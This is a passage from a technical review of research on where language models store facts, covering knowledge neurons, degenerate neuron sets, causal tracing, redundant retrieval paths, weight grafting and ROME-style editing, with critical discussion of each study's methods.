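They called a fact inconsistent only if its score was below 0.1, so a fact could count as consistent even if its wordings selected mostly different neurons. Suppose that three wordings select five neurons each, and that two neurons are selected by two wordings and the rest by only one. The wordings select 13 different neurons, so the score is 2/13, or about 0.15, and the fact counts as consistent.

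Many facts failed even this test. The table shows the share of facts that were inconsistent under Dai and colleagues' method, and the share that were inconsistent under all three search methods tested.

| Model | Inconsistent, Dai and colleagues' method (%) | Inconsistent, all three methods (%) | Average score of consistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44 | 42 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 60 | 55 | 0.21 |
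| LLaMA3-8B | 84 | 77 | 0.16 |

The three methods are all variants of integrated gradients, so their agreement does not show that a different kind of search would give the same result. (The paper also reports a highly significant difference in score between consistent and inconsistent facts. Since the researchers had divided the facts by that score, they could hardly have found anything else.)

The inconsistency also showed up when Chen and colleagues tried to erase facts by zeroing the weights of selected neurons. The scores below are for LLaMA3-8B and run from 0 to 1. Higher is better, except for perplexity.

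| Facts and neurons zeroed | Original prompt | Reworded prompts | Unrelated prompts | Rise in perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent facts, neurons for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4 |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5 |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105 |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons that score well across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9 |

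For inconsistent facts, zeroing the neurons for one wording hardly affected the other wordings. Zeroing the neurons for every wording did affect them, but it also damaged the model. Part of that damage may come from zeroing more neurons, because the comparison did not include an equal number of random neurons to rule this out.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons belong to the query rather than the fact, an idea they call query localisation. The bottom row of the table complicates that conclusion. For that row, they chose neurons by taking 0.7 times each neuron's average score over all the wordings and subtracting 0.3 times the standard deviation. With nine wordings, a neuron that scores highly for one and zero for the other eight gets a negative total, so this rule favours neurons that many wordings share. Zeroing the chosen neurons erased the facts under reworded prompts nearly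 as well as it did for consistent facts, which scored 0.33. The different wordings of many inconsistent facts therefore seem to share some neurons.

The consistency score can be low even when a fact has a core of neurons shared across wordings. Suppose that five neurons are selected for a fact under every wording, and that each of nine wordings also selects 20 neurons of its own. The score is then 5/185, or 0.03. Dai and colleagues used a second filter to remove neurons tied to one wording, but the consistency score is calculated without it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a search with a single prompt finds neurons for that prompt, but much weaker evidence that the fact has no neurons of its own.

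The second part of query localisation is the proposal that attention selects which neurons supply the answer. Chen and colleagues identified the tokens that received the most attention in each head and suppressed attention to them. The activations of the neurons for that prompt's wording fell and the answer became less likely, while the neurons for other wordings changed little. Some effect of this kind is inevitable, because attention brings the subject and relation to the position where later neurons use them. A further control, such as suppressing an equal amount of attention elsewhere, would be needed to show that attention selects between different sets of neurons that store the fact.

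### Neurons that stand in for one another

The same group had already found facts that a model can still recall after losing any one of their neurons. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a fact with ten selected neurons. Suppressing either neurons 1 and 2 or neurons 3, 4 and 5 has little effect on the answer, but suppressing all five makes it much less likely. The two interchangeable "Paris" neurons discussed earlier behave the same way.

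They call these degenerate knowledge neurons, after a term in biology for different structures that can do the same job. Unlike a spare copy, each set may also serve other facts, so deleting it could do harm even if this fact survives. Formally, let $p$ be the probability of the answer and $p_{-S}$ the probability after suppressing a set of neurons $S$. A set $D$ is degenerate if

$$p - p_{-S} \le T_{\text{low}} \text{ for every smaller set } S \text{ within } D, \qquad p - p_{-D} > T_{\text{high}}$$

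where $T_{\text{low}}$ and $T_{\text{high}}$ are thresholds that the researcher chooses.

Every neuron in such a set looks irrelevant when ablated alone. The usual compromise, screening neurons with gradients and then confirming them by ablation, would therefore discard these neurons as false positives. Chen and colleagues instead start from a gradient shortlist, keep the neurons whose individual suppression has little effect, and then suppress those in pairs.

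They stopped at pairs because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten neurons form 45 pairs but 1,023 non-empty sets. Exhaustive ablation can't solve the problem, because without a shortlist even testing every pair would take too long. The 352,256 neurons of LLaMA-2-7B form 62 billion pairs, which would take nearly a century to test at the 20 forward passes per second assumed earlier.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, removed the restriction to pairs. They grouped shortlisted neurons by the strength of the connections between them, then kept each group that could support the answer on its own. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B, the answer's probability fell by less than 20 per cent as long as one group remained active. It fell by roughly 40 to 60 per cent once the last group was suppressed too.

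The selection rule partly guarantees the small initial fall, since it keeps only groups that preserve the answer by themselves. The sudden drop at the end is more informative because the rule does not guarantee it. Even after that drop, about half the probability remained, so other parts of the model must also support the answer.

The paper also gives some evidence that these neurons stay important when facts change. Chen and colleagues trained both models on altered versions of 3,334 facts and recorded which neurons' weights changed most. The overlap with the degenerate neurons they had already found was 80 per cent in GPT-2 and 82 per cent in LLaMA2-7B. For ordinary knowledge neurons it was 61 and 52 per cent, and for random neurons 3 and 0.6 per cent. However, they pooled the neurons for all the facts, so the overlap shows where these models adjust to new facts of this kind but does not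 show that each fact has its own location.

### Stable layers and unstable neurons

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report a small experiment which suggests that a model may encode a piece of knowledge in specific parameters. They worded one claim, about the currency Leonardo DiCaprio uses, in three ways. For each wording, they measured the size of the gradient in the second feed-forward matrix of each of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers. The gradient size varied across the layers in a very similar way for all three wordings.

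This is only one claim, with 32 numbers for each wording. Without a different claim's profile for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the similarity has anything to do with DiCaprio. A layer's total also does not show which neurons produced it. Suppose the gradient sizes for neurons A to D are 3, 0, 1 and 0 under one wording and 0, 3, 0 and 1 under another. The layer's total is 4 both times, but no neuron contributes to both. Layer totals can therefore stay stable across wordings even when the neurons behind them change, as they did in the consistency test.

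Qin and colleagues wanted to explain ripple effects, the changes that an edit to one fact should cause in related facts. If an edit makes DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, for example, the model should also say that he speaks Arabic. Their main experiment compares the gradients of two answers' probabilities over the whole model, using the same cosine measure that MemFlex applies to modules. An edit to one fact should affect another more strongly when their gradients are similar, because a small step that changes one answer also changes the other. Gradient similarity correlated with the strength of the ripple effects, at up to 0.85 across edits with ROME and MEMIT.

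But gradient similarity did not match similarity in meaning. The gradients for "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" were very similar, and after the edit the models answered "Syria" to both. When the researchers edited a fact in English or Chinese and tested it in the other language, the gradient similarity was mostly near zero and the edit carried over poorly. One explanation is that the gradient depends heavily on the words in the prompt. This is simpler than supposing that the gradient marks where a model stores a fact, because then one fact would have two locations and a claim would share its location with its denial.

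A few neurons could be shared even when the cosine is near zero, because they would barely affect a cosine computed over billions of weights. Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for such neurons in two older multilingual models by keeping only those that integrated gradients selected in every language. They report that editing these neurons changed a fact across languages more successfully than existing methods did.

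The layer where a fact is located is not perfectly stable either. Benz and colleagues used causal tracing to locate individual facts in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers.

| Prompt | Answer | Traced layer |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
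| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |

These are a few examples from a software demonstration, and Benz and colleagues say that the results tended to converge on a similar region. A peak can also move a long way without much change in the profile. If layers 12, 16 and 20 have tracing effects of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.30, a tiny change can move the peak from layer 16 to layer 12 or 20. This instability matters mostly for methods such as ROME that must pick a single layer.

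With the Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was already among the ten leading candidates by layer 2 or 3, long before the traced layer. This stopped when the researchers moved "downtown" away from the end of the prompt, so the model was probably associating "downtown" with Seattle. Anyone searching with the original prompts could easily mistake that association for knowledge about the Space Needle.

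### More than one route to the answer

If several sets of neurons can support a fact, several sequences of layers may too. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* looks for such sequences by following the hidden state of a prompt's subject. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the researchers first find the earliest layer after which Merkel's hidden state can stay fixed and the model still answers "German". They then look for the layers up to that point that this hidden state must pass through, skipping as many as possible. At the skipped layers, they insert activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates so that those layers cannot supply "German".

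They did this for 2,000 prompts in each of two models. After finding one path, they searched again and allowed the path to end later.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average last layer needed | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer (%) | 33.1 | 78.6 |
| Prompts with a different, later path (%) | 80.1 | 82.7 |
| Average last layer on the later path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

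A single layer was rarely enough to produce the right answer. Most paths in LLaMA used every layer up to the last one needed, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen's paths better. For about a third of prompts in each model, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other also produced the right answer.

The alternative paths could explain why a fact survives damage to the layers where it seemed to be stored. But it is unclear whether a model uses these paths when nobody intervenes, and the paper acknowledges that they may be leftovers from training. Their depth also depends on the intervention. When the researchers gave the skipped layers a copy of the earlier hidden state for Merkel instead of the activations for Gates, LLaMA's later paths ended at layer 17.7 on average, up from 13.9.

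A layer on a path may only convert the subject's hidden state into a form that a later layer can use, without storing the fact itself. The paper suggests this as a reason for the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found between the layers that tracing identifies and the layers that are good to edit, since an edit could succeed at any necessary stage.

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) tested weights more directly by moving them between models. They trained models on new facts about which actors had appeared together, mostly in invented films. They then ran the original model but switched to the newly trained weights while it processed certain tokens. Switching weights preserves what the model has already computed, whereas replacing an activation overwrites it.

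The model did nearly as well as the fully trained one when it used the trained weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt. When it used them everywhere except those two positions, it almost never ranked the co-star among its top five tokens. In some cases, using them at just one of the two positions was enough. The model can therefore add information about the co-star while processing the actor's name, or retrieve the co-star just before answering. Retrieval at the last token was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT2-XL and Pythia.

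To narrow down the second route, Nief and colleagues used the fact that a language model trained on "A starred with B" does not learn "B starred with A". They trained one model on a single direction, so that it learned the form of the task but not the answer to the reverse question, and another on both directions. They then transplanted weights from the second model into the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama 3, transplanting the feed-forward layers and attention output matrices from the last quarter of the model was enough to recover most of the performance.

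A quarter of a model's layers still contains a very large number of weights, and a position in the prompt is not a location in the weights, because a transformer applies the same weights to every token. Facts learned in brief extra training may also differ from facts that appeared many times in the original training. When Nief and colleagues used twenty Wikipedia articles about real new films, both positions together again nearly matched full training, but each position alone was weaker than before.

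### Subjects and relations

The traced location also depends on which part of the fact the researcher disturbs. Causal tracing usually adds noise to the subject, such as "France". *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead added noise to the words for the relation, such as "capital of", in 1,207 factual statements. The strongest effects moved from the lower feed-forward layers to higher feed-forward layers and to middle and upper attention layers.

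They take this as evidence that models store relations separately from entities. But causal tracing can only find activations that carry the information the noise removed. Removing "France" could therefore point to different layers than removing "capital", even if a single matrix linked both to "Paris".

Wei and colleagues' editing results are harder to interpret. Edits made through the relation scored between 91 and 100 per cent when tested through the relation, but only 16 to 31 per cent when tested through the entity. Edits made through the entity scored at least 91 per cent on both tests. If the knowledge were held in two separate stores, edits made through either one should fail when tested through the other. Wei and colleagues also give no scores for the unedited models, so it is unclear whether the relation edits changed the entity scores at all.

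### Compact in other coordinates

A fact that involves many neurons may still be a single direction in the space of their activations. Consider four neurons whose activations can be negative, as in Llama's gated layers, and four facts that each produce a different pattern:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Rome | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| Madrid | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
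| Dublin | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |

The four patterns are perpendicular, so each fact is one number when the activations are written in terms of the patterns. Subtracting the "Paris" pattern from the activations removes that fact completely and leaves the other three unchanged. Ranking the neurons would suggest that none of the facts has a location, because every neuron takes part in every fact. Zeroing neuron 1, for example, removes a quarter of the strength of each pattern.

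Superposition goes further by fitting more features into a layer than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is fully on, the other two read −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero, so they do not interfere. If two features are on together, each reads only 0.5. Superposition therefore works well when few features are active at once. This is plausible for facts, since most text involves very few of the facts a model has learned. LLaMA-2-7B probably stores many more facts than it has feed-forward neurons, so sharing neurons between facts would be useful.

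Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that one neuron can have different meanings in different contexts, and that researchers can decompose neurons into features that are easier to interpret. They kept neurons as their unit because neurons are easier to test and edit. But if a fact involves a thousand neurons with nearly equal scores, slight changes in wording will change which few pass the threshold, and the selected sets will barely overlap. Researchers could tell whether the underlying pattern had changed by comparing the complete lists of scores, as Niu and colleagues do with their threshold-free measure.

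This cannot be the whole explanation for inconsistent facts, because some neurons seem to depend on the wording. Zeroing the neurons for one wording affected that wording much more than the others. If those neurons were a few of a thousand equal contributors, removing them should have had a similarly small effect on every wording.

Weights can also contain something compact that looks scattered. ROME writes a new fact into a feed-forward layer's second matrix $W$ by adding

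$$\Delta = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $k_*$ is the list of neuron activations for the subject, $v_*$ is the output that will produce the new answer, and $C$ describes the activations that ordinary text produces. Multiplying $W + \Delta$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. In GPT2-XL, the matrix has 10.24 million weights, and the edit can change nearly all of them. Yet the whole change is the product of two lists with 8,000 numbers between them. A map of the altered weights would suggest that the new fact is everywhere in the matrix, although it depends on just one direction going in and one coming out. Facts from ordinary training need not have this form, but the example shows that counting weights or neurons can badly overstate how diffuse a fact is.

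Both gradients and perturbation work in such coordinates. The gradient along any direction needs no further backward pass, and an ablation can subtract the direction from the activations. The difficulty is finding the right direction. One approach is to train a replacement for the feed-forward layer in which only a few neurons are active at a time. Benz and colleagues note that the per-neuron and per-layer views of the key-value memory coincide for such neurons. But the replacement only approximates the original layer, and a researcher who finds "Paris" in one of its neurons still has to work out which of the model's own weights to change.
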